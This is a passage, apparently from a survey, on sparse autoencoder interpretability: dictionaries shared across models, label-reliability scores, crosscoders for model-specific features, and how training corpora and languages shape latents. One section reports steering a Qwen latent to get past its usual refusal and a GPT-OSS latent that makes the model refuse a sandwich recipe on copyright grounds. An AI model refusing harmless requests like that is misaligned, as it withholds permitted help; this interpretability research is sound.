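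The agreement is less complete for any particular token. Each model selects 128 latents per token, and on average all four models have 59 of these in common. Those shared latents alone explain 72.5% of the variance.

### Adding a model without changing the dictionary

Retraining the dictionary for every new model could change the latents and make their labels unreliable. Ognev and colleagues therefore freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. The new encoder learns from the latents that the original models select, and half the time it selects them itself.

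They tested this by training a dictionary on three of the four models and then adding the fourth. The added model's code explained 97–98% as much variance as a dedicated SAE. The dedicated SAEs in this comparison seem to have had less training than those in the table above. Compared with the fully trained ones, the added model's code explained about 94–96% as much variance. Its median correlation with the original models was 0.785, the same as when all four models train together.

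The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different mechanism from ordinary transformers in three quarters of its layers, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a fifth developer. It worked for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B too, although the dictionary was trained only on models without instruction tuning.

Another option is to attach new models to a concept atlas, a set of latents that already have labels. Ognev and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Atlas-Alignment maps the new model's activations into the space of a model that the atlas covers, while Wu and Che fit a decoder from the atlas's latents to the new model. When Ognev and colleagues tried both approaches on Gemma with their own frozen dictionary, the first explained 69% as much variance as a dedicated SAE and the second 80%, compared with 98% for a new encoder and decoder. A decoder alone also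 can't show which latents the new model would activate, because the code still comes from the original models.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) uses adapters to translate each model's activations into a common space, where one SAE with a single encoder and decoder serves all the models. The SAE selects 32 latents per input. Between any two of the four models used to train it, about 24 of the 32 were the same, a Jaccard similarity (shared latents divided by all latents in either set) of 0.59 to 0.61. OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE, scored 0.60 to 0.61 with the others.

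### Shared labels and less consistent effects

A shared dictionary saves labelling work only if a label written once is correct for every model. Ognev and colleagues tested this with FADE (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of four scores that all use a language model as the reader.

For clarity, the reader writes passages that fit the label, and the test compares the latent's strengths on these with its strengths on random passages from a corpus. If *P* is the chance that a written passage activates the latent more strongly than a random one, clarity is

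$$|2P - 1|$$

A clarity of 0.9 means that the written passage wins 95% of the time. Text written from the label can therefore activate the latent, but the latent might also fire on many other things.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text. The reader judges whether each passage expresses the labelled concept, and the score measures how well the latent's activation strength separates the passages that do from those that don't. Purity uses the same passages to check whether strong activation is specific to the concept. A latent that fires on "each" but also on unrelated words has low purity.

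Faithfulness is the only one of the four that involves changing the latent. The model continues some random passages while the researcher sets the latent to several different strengths, and the reader judges how many continuations express the labelled concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the latent at zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

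For example, if the share rises from 10% to 40%, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. This measure is similar to strong faithfulness as defined earlier, but narrower, because it counts only an increase in text about the labelled concept. The latent for "primary" that made Gemma 2 repeat "school" might score badly even though its effect makes sense.

The researchers took 100 latents, wrote one label for each from the passages with the highest combined votes, and calculated the four scores separately in each model. They then checked whether a latent that scores well in one model also scores well in another:

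| Score | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.929 |
| Responsiveness | 0.919 |
| Purity | 0.919 |
| Faithfulness | 0.371 |

The first three scores in one model closely predict the same scores in another, but faithfulness is a weak predictor. When the researchers instead wrote labels from each model's own examples and used the clearest label, the correlations were 0.911 for clarity and 0.459 for faithfulness. With only 100 latents, a measured correlation of 0.37 is consistent with a true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.5, but even 0.5 is far below 0.93.

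A high correlation doesn't mean that the labels are good. If a bad label scores 0.1 in every model and a good one scores 0.95 in every model, the correlation is perfect. The faithfulness score may also be noisy, since it depends on sampled text and a reader's judgments. If repeating the test on the same model gave scores that correlated at only 0.5, then the scores of latents with identical effects in two models would also correlate at about 0.5. Repeating the test within each model would show how much of the gap is noise.

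Agreement was also partial in other tests of what the latents do. Ognev and colleagues calculated Arad and colleagues' input and output scores for shared latents. Across models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. Even the input score partly depends on a latent's effect, because it involves the tokens that the latent promotes.

In another test, they amplified each of 280 latents and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each model. For the median latent, the overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This underestimates the agreement, because it counts only identical strings. For example, a latent for the study of rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3. But some latents promoted incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

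They also steered each model with 12 shared latents. Steering at twice a latent's usual strong activation raised the share of texts that expressed the labelled concept by 30 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, but made the texts less coherent. Random latents had almost no effect. The latents for rock layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models, while those for month names, large quantities and years in citations worked in none. Some of the shared structure is therefore causal, but how well steering works depends on both the latent and the model.

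### How many latents have a clear label?

Ognev and colleagues set a strict threshold, counting a label as reliable only if its clarity was at least 0.9. Only 10.6% of the combinations of label and model passed (roughly 40 out of 400). The dedicated SAEs did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so sharing the dictionary does not seem to be the cause. Writing a separate label for each model raised the shared dictionary's pass rate to 21.7%.

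Even the labels that passed averaged only 0.46 for purity and 0.28 for faithfulness, though they averaged 0.98 for clarity. The correlations in the table include all 100 latents, most of which have labels that would fail this filter.

When a label's clarity reached 0.9 in at least one model, its average clarity across all four was 0.85. This is good evidence that reliable labels carry over between models. But only 17.2% of the latents met this threshold, which may be too strict for latents with a real but complicated meaning.

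The result was more favourable for 90 latents that the researchers labelled separately for each model, using the examples that activated the latent most strongly in that model. For 88 of them, all four labels described the same concept. But the researchers had chosen these latents partly because many models used them and their activations correlated strongly, so the result shows that well-matched latents have the same meaning but is weak evidence about a typical latent.

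### Does joint training manufacture the agreement?

Much of the agreement may come from the training itself. Joint selection makes all the models use the same latents, and the loss rewards each model's code for reconstructing the others. In the example with scores (4, 3, 0) and (0, 300, 400), joint selection makes both models use latent 2, although model 1 alone would have chosen latent 1 and model 2 alone would have chosen latent 3. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the training optimizes two of their three signs of agreement, namely choosing the same latents and giving them correlated strengths.

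In an early version of the method, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. SPARC's median correlation was 0.94 under joint selection and zero under solo selection, which shows how misleading a score under joint selection can be, although part of the drop occurred because Gemma, when selecting alone, used only a quarter of the dictionary, and most of the remaining latents fired rarely.

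The first reply is that SharedSAE's latents still agree when each model selects latents separately, with the median correlation falling only from 0.90 to 0.785. This removes joint selection from the test, but the encoders were still trained with it.

Their second reply is that new models can join the frozen dictionary. The original latents can't adjust to a new model, so they must already describe something in its activations. This argument is stronger, but the new encoder also learns to imitate the original models' selections. Suppose we trained a simple detector for French text on each of four models. The detectors would agree closely because they all learned the same task. This would show that each model's activations distinguish French from other text, but not that "French" is one of the units into which each model's activity naturally divides. SharedSAE seems to establish the same limited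 result for thousands of latents at once.

The researchers also ran several controls:

- A direct linear map from one model's activations to another's explained 61% of the variance, compared with 73% for the shared code, so the dictionary does more than a simple translation.
- On Wikipedia, which SharedSAE had not trained on, the median correlation was still 0.72. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes from the models and not from the SAE's training text. It could still come from the models' own training texts, which probably overlap.
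- On invented data with 512 known concepts, the shared dictionary recovered them as well as separate SAEs did, and recovery collapsed in a version where the models had nothing in common.
- The decoder directions are arranged somewhat similarly in different models. RSA, the measure of arrangement that Lan and colleagues used, gave 0.31 for latents that all four models use, and zero when the pairs were shuffled. This doesn't depend on how the models select latents, but it is weaker evidence than the correlations.

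The objection applies more to the agreement in labels than to the agreement in effects. Clarity, responsiveness and purity all depend on when a latent fires, and the training makes latents fire together. With activations correlated at 0.785, the same label should get similar scores in each model. Faithfulness depends on what the later layers do with the latent, which the loss does not directly reward. Part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.37 may therefore reflect what SharedSAE optimizes. For the same reason, the modest agreement in effects may be better evidence about the models than the much higher agreement in labels.

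All of these results come from models with one to two billion parameters, and the training text was English. The main experiments use one layer in each model, about 85% of the way through. In a smaller test at half depth, SharedSAE explained 92–96% as much variance as dedicated SAEs, but the researchers did not repeat the full set of tests. Middle layers could give a different split, since the latents that promote particular tokens tend to be in the last third of a model.

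### Features that only one model has

Ognev and colleagues found only 24 latents in SharedSAE (0.07% of the dictionary) that responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. This does not show that the four models have almost no features of their own, because a method that rewards shared latents will tend not to find features specific to one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for such features in models from different families. With a standard crosscoder, researchers look for a latent whose direction is long in model A and short in model B, using the ratio

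$$\frac{\|d^A\|}{\|d^A\| + \|d^B\|}$$

A ratio near 1 suggests that only model A uses the latent. But training favours shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model's. In a crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most specific to Llama had a ratio of 0.89 on average, so even they had some weight in Qwen. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that latents specific to one model tend to be active more often and to have several unrelated meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

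Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one that both share. Latents reserved for Llama can't help reconstruct Qwen's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared. This crosscoder explained the same fraction of variance as the standard one (0.817). On synthetic data, it found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model, but it usually also produced more false positives.

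Here the training could make the models look more different than they are. A reserved latent is exclusive to one model by design, so a concept that both models represent could occupy one reserved latent in each. The researchers check for this with a test that doesn't use the crosscoder's mapping between models. They train a linear map from model A's activations to model B's and use it to translate the latent's direction into model B's activation space. They then steer each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not carry over at all.

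One latent reserved for Qwen, with a score of 5, concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it made Qwen produce text resembling propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, while steering it the opposite way produced a more truthful answer than Qwen's usual refusal. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism that also scored 5. In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

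These are selected examples, and most of the latents in the reserved parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depend on the random seed. Three training runs with the same settings all produced the broad Communist Party latent, but only two produced the American exceptionalism latent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that when a latent is exclusive to one model, the representation is exclusive but the concept may not be. Llama can encode the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Two models could therefore both represent a concept even though no linear map takes one model's representation to the other's, which is the reverse of SharedSAE's result.

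## How the training text changes the features

Training an SAE on different text can change its latents more than using a different random seed, even if the language model stays the same. In a comparison on GPT-2 small, SAEs that differed only in seed matched on about 55% of their latents, while those that differed only in training text matched on 6% to 29%. In response, some researchers train a separate SAE for each field, some add specialist latents to a general SAE, and others have the language model write the SAE's training text.

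### The model's corpus and the SAE's corpus

A model learns its representations from its own training corpus, and the SAE's training corpus determines which of them the SAE has to reconstruct. A model trained on the whole web may distinguish viruses from bacteria, but an SAE trained on its activations for children's stories will rarely have to reconstruct that distinction. The earlier concern that models agree because they learned from the same text was about the model's corpus, whereas most of the experiments below keep the model fixed and vary only the SAE's corpus.

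An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training reduces its average error over the whole corpus. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens with strength *s*, and its direction is perpendicular to those of all the other features. Leaving it out of the dictionary then raises the average squared error by

$$p\,s^2$$

If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best dictionary with room for *m* latents contains the *m* features that would add the most mean squared reconstruction error if left out. A feature that marks the end of a harmful request might have a strength of 10 and occur once in a million tokens of web text, so leaving it out would add an error of 0.0001. A feature for legal citations might have a strength of only 3 but occur once in 10,000 tokens, so leaving it out would add 0.0009. If there is room for only one of them, the SAE should learn legal citations. In chat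 logs, harmful requests might occur once in 1,000 tokens. Leaving out that feature would then add 0.1, so the SAE should learn it instead.

A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but it may need to be extremely wide to capture them. In Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them (cited in O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon*).

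### Changing the corpus or changing the seed

Seonglae Cho (2025), in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small, changing one setting at a time. The corpora were TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, and three collections built largely from web pages (OpenWebText, the Pile and RedPajama). Cho compared decoder directions by best match, with a fixed threshold. These are the results for layer 8, with 12,288 latents in each dictionary:

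| What differs between the two SAEs | Latents matched |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 55–56% |
| Type of SAE | 43–60% |
| Number of active latents per token | 33–56% |
| Corpus: Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Corpus: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Corpus: OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| Corpus: Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| Corpus: RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

Even when both corpora were broad web text, dictionaries trained on different corpora agreed about half as often as dictionaries trained with different seeds. The SAEs in the corpus comparison seem to have shared a seed, which tends to raise agreement, so the table may understate the effect of the corpus.

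Cho found that larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, as did Paulo and Belrose. The match between seeds was 71–83% with 3,072 latents, 66–71% with 6,144 and about 55% with 12,288. Cho had expected the opposite, reasoning that larger dictionaries would come closer to some ideal complete set of features. Cho suspects that dictionaries of different sizes describe the text at different levels of detail, and that a small dictionary leaves fewer ways to describe it.

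The exact percentages are uncertain. They all come from one small model, and Cho points out that using the best match can overstate agreement. Initializing the weights differently might also make the dictionaries more stable. Some of the disagreement may be due to short training. Cho later reported that only about 70% of latents matched between SAEs trained on 100 million and 400 million tokens, although the loss had barely changed.

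Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect of training length by comparing SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same corpus. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so a researcher who watches only the reconstruction error could stop training long before the latents settle. But short training can't easily explain why changing the corpus had a larger effect than changing the seed in Cho's experiment.

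### Different latents, similar reconstructions

Cho tested whether SAEs trained on one corpus could reconstruct GPT-2's activations on another. The SAEs trained on web text did well on each other's corpora, with explained variance close to 1, but the squared error and the damage to GPT-2's predictions were two to three times as large as on an SAE's own corpus. SAEs trained on TinyStories did poorly on the other corpora.

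Dictionaries with different latents can reconstruct the same activations. Suppose a model represents "medical" as (1, 0) and "question" as (0, 1). A web corpus contains medical articles, with activation (2, 0), and questions about other things, with activation (0, 1). An SAE trained on this corpus learns the two directions separately. A corpus of medical exams contains medical explanations, with activation (2, 0), and medical questions, with activation (2, 1). The penalty on summed strengths is smaller when one latent represents the combination, so an SAE trained on the exams learns "medical" and "medical question", with directions (1, 0) and (0.89, 0.45).

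The "question" latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the exam dictionary is 0.45, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet the web SAE reconstructs medical questions perfectly, with strengths of 2 and 1 on its latents. The exam SAE reconstructs ordinary questions less accurately. Because latents can't have negative strengths, its closest reconstruction of an ordinary question, (0, 1), is (0.4, 0.2), which captures only a fifth of the squared length.

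A dictionary can therefore have high explained variance on a new corpus and still divide the text in an unhelpful way. High explained variance supports a claim of weak faithfulness on that corpus, but it doesn't show whether any latent corresponds to the concept a researcher wants to find.

### No single latent for refusal

An earlier study had shown how much this can matter for one concept. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw 400 million tokens, but one corpus was the Pile and the other was LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. By the usual measures, each SAE did somewhat worse on the other's corpus:

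| SAE trained on | Tested on | Explained variance | Cross-entropy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 97.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 74.2% | 93.7% |

Kissane and colleagues then tested how few latents each SAE needed to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", which Arditi and colleagues had identified. This direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones, calculated here from 64 pairs of instructions. One latent from the chat SAE did about as well as 32 from the Pile SAE, a far larger difference than one would expect from the general scores.

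The latents that contributed most were also easier to interpret in the chat SAE than in the Pile SAE. In the chat SAE, two of the top three fired at the end of harmful requests and the third at the end of harmless ones. One of the Pile SAE's top three fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE had a harm-related latent, but it fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. The researchers explain this with the frequency argument above. The Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, so a latent for the instructions would be a poor use of a limited dictionary.

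Kissane and colleagues also compared the effect of the SAE's corpus with the effect of the model's own training, using the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which has no chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations for the Pile. For this direction, the choice of text for the SAE mattered more than whether the model had received chat training. They caution that they studied one small model and trained one SAE per corpus, so they can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the random seed. A gap of 32 latents to one seems unlikely to come from the seed alone, but training with a second seed would have been an easy way to check.

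### SAEs for a single field

If a general SAE uses its latents for common features, an SAE trained only on medical text should have more latents available for medical ones. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Their corpus had about 195,000 question-and-answer examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. About 183,000 of the examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, so the corpus is narrower than "medical text" might suggest. They compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope's general SAEs for the same models, at the same dictionary sizes.

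The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity and preserved the models' predictions better. The researchers also fitted a linear map from the original activation to the SAE's error. If a linear map can predict much of the error, the SAE has probably missed features that it could have represented as directions. The map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, which suggests that these SAEs missed fewer such features.

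A language model labelled the latents and then used those labels to take the detection test. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if a label matches most of the activating passages and few others.

| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopedic injuries | 1.00 | The term "often" | 0.98 |
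| Taste sensations | 0.94 | Articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | "Overall" in summaries | 0.91 |

The examples listed for the two dictionaries are about equally predictable, but a latent for mononucleosis is more informative about medicine than one for "often". These are selected examples, though, and the medical SAE also has latents for plain wording. One, labelled "lapse feature", fires on the word "prolapse" whether it refers to a heart valve or the uterus.

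The comparison strongly favours the medical SAEs because O'Neill and colleagues labelled and scored latents on the same dataset they had used to train those SAEs. Gemma Scope was not built for that dataset, and they don't report how the medical SAEs perform on other text. A language model scored the labels, so it would take a test with medical experts to establish that the labels help those experts.

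*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with important parts frozen at random values can come close to fully trained ones in reconstruction and in label scores. Good results on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The finding doesn't explain why medical training improved reconstruction, but it means that the improvement doesn't prove the dictionary is more faithful.

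### Adding latents to an existing SAE

Retraining an SAE for each field discards the labels that people already have. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, instead freeze a general SAE and train a small second one on its mistakes. If $\hat{x}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of an activation *x*, the second SAE reads *x* and learns to predict the error:

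$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

Suppose the third number in an activation stands for chemistry and the general SAE has no latent for it. For the activation (2, 1, 3), the general SAE returns (2, 1, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 3). The second SAE, or module, learns the direction (0, 0, 1) and adds back the missing (0, 0, 3). On text without chemistry, none of its latents should be active. The researchers removed the module's decoder offset, so it adds nothing when its latents are inactive.

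They tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B with a general SAE trained on educational web pages. Each module had 1,024 latents, used about five per token and trained on a billion tokens from its field. The table shows explained variance, with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole SAE for comparison:

| Method | Chemistry | General text, after chemistry training | UN debates | General text, after UN training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
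| General SAE | 0.571 | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| General SAE with module | 0.716 | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuned SAE | 0.837 | 0.448 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

Fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives the best results on specialist text but severely degrades the SAE on general text. The module achieves a little over half of that improvement on chemistry and about half on UN debates, with almost no loss on other text. With three modules running together, explained variance on general text stays at 0.712 or higher. However, modules trained on fewer than 100 million tokens can reduce it by up to 31%.

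The new latents seem to differ from those in the general SAE. For one labelled "oxygen in chemical contexts", the three closest latents in the general SAE concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. In the detection test, the chemistry module's labels averaged 0.75 and the general SAE's averaged 0.67, but these averages aren't directly comparable because Koriagin and colleagues scored the module on chemistry text and the general SAE on web text.

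The module learns only what the general SAE fails to reconstruct, so it can add missing latents to the dictionary but can't reorganize the existing ones. In the refusal study, the Pile SAE could partly rebuild the refusal direction by combining dozens of loosely related latents. A module trained on chat text would learn only from the remainder, and might never learn one clear latent for the end of a harmful request.

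### Training on the model's own text

Text can also be unsuitable for training an SAE if it is unlike anything the model has learned, because some latents may then describe the text rather than the model. *FaithfulSAE* tries to avoid this by training the SAE on text generated by the model itself. The model repeatedly generates text from only a start-of-document marker until the corpus has about 100 million tokens. This corpus is an approximate sample of what the model learned from its own training text.

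When two SAEs are trained on the same corpus from different seeds, the share of latents that recur depends on the corpus. For Pythia 2.8B, which has had no training on instructions, the share was 29% with text the model had generated itself and 13–22% with three collections of instructions. Text generated by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%, so it seems to matter that the text comes from the same model. But the advantage nearly disappeared for SAEs trained on Pythia 1.4B, where self-generated text and two of the three instruction corpora all gave 71%.

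Training on self-generated text usually made the latents less stable than training on web text. The share of stable latents was lower than with the Pile in all five models tested, and lower than with FineWeb, another web corpus, in four. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 18% with self-generated text and 22% with either web corpus. The researchers suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models know, but that the generated samples were not. The first tokens of Gemma's samples, for example, covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

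A second measure counts "fake features", latents that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. Self-generated text reduced their number in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, perhaps because they had already been trained on the Pile, one of the web corpora in the comparison. But fake features are rare with any corpus. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made up 0.42% of the 16,384 latents with self-generated text and 0.53% with the Pile, or about 68 and 88 latents.

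The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the reconstructed activations, for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. SAEs trained on self-generated text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 cases, some by tiny margins (0.6889 against 0.6888 in one). The results suggest that a badly mismatched corpus does harm, but not that a model's own output is better than good web text. Using self-generated text also doesn't help with rare concepts, since they will appear about as rarely in the output of a model that imitates its training corpus as in the corpus itself.

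### Latents chosen on one kind of text

A third corpus matters when researchers choose a latent to stand for a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied this for the concept of whether a question can be answered, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents on instruction-tuned Gemma 2. The researchers searched for latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, and tested the best ones on four other datasets. One has similar questions about passages, and another has yes-or-no questions. In the third, the model has to calculate *n / v* from a list of variables that may lack one of the values. In the fourth, it has to give the age of a person who is either a famous actor or has a made-up name.

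At layer 31, the best latents reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations. Results varied widely on the other datasets. Several latents did well on the equations, and a few did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The top latents did poorly on the yes-or-no questions. Combining up to five latents improved on the best single latent for SQuAD but not for the other datasets. Five rephrased versions of the prompt made little difference, so its wording was not the problem.

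The dictionary often contained a better latent that the search had missed. When the researchers searched on each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy every time, but the latents differed. The SAE's training corpus stayed the same, so the failure comes from choosing a latent on one kind of text and assuming it means the same on others.

It's also possible that the model has no general feature for answerability. A latent for unfamiliar names would do well on the celebrity questions, and one for undefined variables would do well on the equations, but neither represents "unanswerable" in general. In that case no search method would find a latent that works on all the types of question, and its absence wouldn't be a flaw in the SAE. The experiment can't distinguish this from a general feature that the SAE has split into several latents.

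*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports a related problem on images, where a latent can detect a new concept accurately but cover only part of it. Some information was also easier to get from the original activations than from the latents. On a set of photographs, a linear classifier on the activations achieved an F1 of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents achieved at most 0.897. However, the two methods did not have equal supervision.

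### Clearer to specialists, less general

Training a dictionary on text from one field gives more detail in that field but less coverage of others. For example, a dictionary trained on medical exams can include a latent for the catalase test, which distinguishes species of bacteria. A microbiologist can predict when that latent will fire, but most people can't. Almost anyone can predict when a latent for "often" will fire on almost any English text, though a microbiologist learns nothing from it. If we require every reader to understand every latent on every corpus, we will favour dictionaries of common words. For specialist latents, it makes more sense to specify a narrower set of readers and texts and test the labels on those.

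A similar trade-off appears within a single corpus. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on activations picked to be as far as possible from those already chosen, which gives unusual ones more weight. The second method produced better label scores in 79% of comparisons, but random choice generally gave better reconstruction. An SAE trained on more unusual activations can have latents that are easier to describe but represent typical text less well.

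Specialization may not always do so much harm. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs to help search medical documents and found that sparsity reduced the loss of quality on datasets outside the training data. But this was a supervised search task, so the result is weak evidence about whether the latents keep their meanings.

Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and reuse it for any purpose, but now think this much less likely. They suggest either training very wide SAEs on diverse text or finding ways to adapt an existing SAE with little compute. Very wide SAEs may take more compute than adaptation. Koriagin and colleagues cite work suggesting that a dictionary would need billions of latents to capture rare concepts reliably. Adding modules to an existing SAE keeps the old labels and adds new ones only where someone needs them, but the researchers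 have combined only three modules at a time, and it is unclear how much hundreds of them would interfere with one another.

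## Are features shared across languages and scripts?

A multilingual language model seems to use some of the same grammatical features across languages, such as one for plural nouns. It also has latents for individual languages, and many of these change when the same sentences are written in a different script. It is less clear whether models each trained on a single language learn matching features. Many SAEs are trained mainly on English text, which could hide features that belong to other languages or make features look more widely shared than they are.

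### Grammar in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from a dataset that labels each word's grammatical properties. For each property in each language, they trained a linear probe on activations from the model's middle layer. For example, one probe might detect the past tense in French and another the past tense in Turkish.

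To find the latents that each probe depended on, they then trained an SAE for each model on 250 million tokens of the Pile, estimated how much each latent affected each probe's output, and kept the top 32. The overlap between languages, measured by Jaccard similarity, was as high as 50% for some properties. With two languages, that would mean about 21 of the 32 latents were the same. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was mostly similar in the two models, so a balanced mix of languages in training doesn't seem to be necessary for languages to share latents.

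Some overlap would occur even between unrelated properties, because a few latents affect many probes. On average, two different properties shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%, which makes sense because many languages mark both with the same word ending or pronoun.

In the ablation test, the researchers removed every latent that was in the top 32 for at least two languages. For Llama 3, this lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Some drop was expected, since they had selected the latents for their influence on the probes. The more informative result is that removing only the quarter of these latents that mattered in the most languages lowered performance nearly as far, to 64%.

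The probes aren't part of the model, so this test doesn't show that the model uses the latents. To test that, Brinkmann and colleagues amplified a single latent while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely changed its other properties. But for some properties one latent was not enough, and some interventions produced nonsense. The researchers also chose the latents by hand and had to tune the strength of the intervention for each property and language. Some latents with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the text the model wrote.

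There is similar evidence for word meanings in a larger model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how features influence each other inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's summary, when the model is asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness become active and trigger a feature for largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. Anthropic also reports that larger models share more of this circuitry between languages. Size may not be the only cause, since larger models often train on more text too.

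### Shared features may not be interchangeable

If a latent means the same thing in German and Chinese, its strength on a German text should be able to replace its strength on the Chinese translation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on school mathematics problems. Five models solved the problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the researchers kept only the problems with valid reasoning in all six languages.

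At each selected layer, they trained an ordinary SAE and a Geometry-Invariant SAE, which adds contrastive training to make the codes for different languages more alike. They then swapped the strengths of shared latents between languages and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They treated a small change per latent as a sign that the latents are interchangeable.

The Geometry-Invariant SAE made the languages' codes more alike at nearly every layer, as measured by the overlap in latents and by how similarly the codes arranged the same inputs. But codes that were more alike were not consistently more interchangeable. SharedSAE had a similar result across models, where latents matched much more closely in when they fired than in what they did.

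The swap test also has a weakness. A latent that the model doesn't use would pass perfectly, because changing it has no effect on the output. Ablating the same latents would help check whether they affect the output at all.

### Latents for a single language

To find latents that belong to one language, researchers need a measure of how specific a latent is. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used translations of the same sentences into ten languages. If $\mu_s^L$ is the average strength of latent *s* on text in language *L*, and there are *K* languages, their measure is

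$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

which is the latent's average strength in *L* minus its average in the other languages.

This measure favours strong latents over exclusive ones. Suppose latent X has an average strength of 10 on French, 6 on Spanish and 0 on the other eight languages, while latent Y has 3 on French and 0 on everything else. For French, X scores 10 − 6/9 = 9.3 and Y scores only 3, although only Y responds to French alone. Something similar happens in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the latent that ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish.

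Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, instead measured how often a latent fires. Let $p_k$ be the share of tokens in language *k* on which it is active. They divide these shares by their sum to get $q_k$ and compute the entropy

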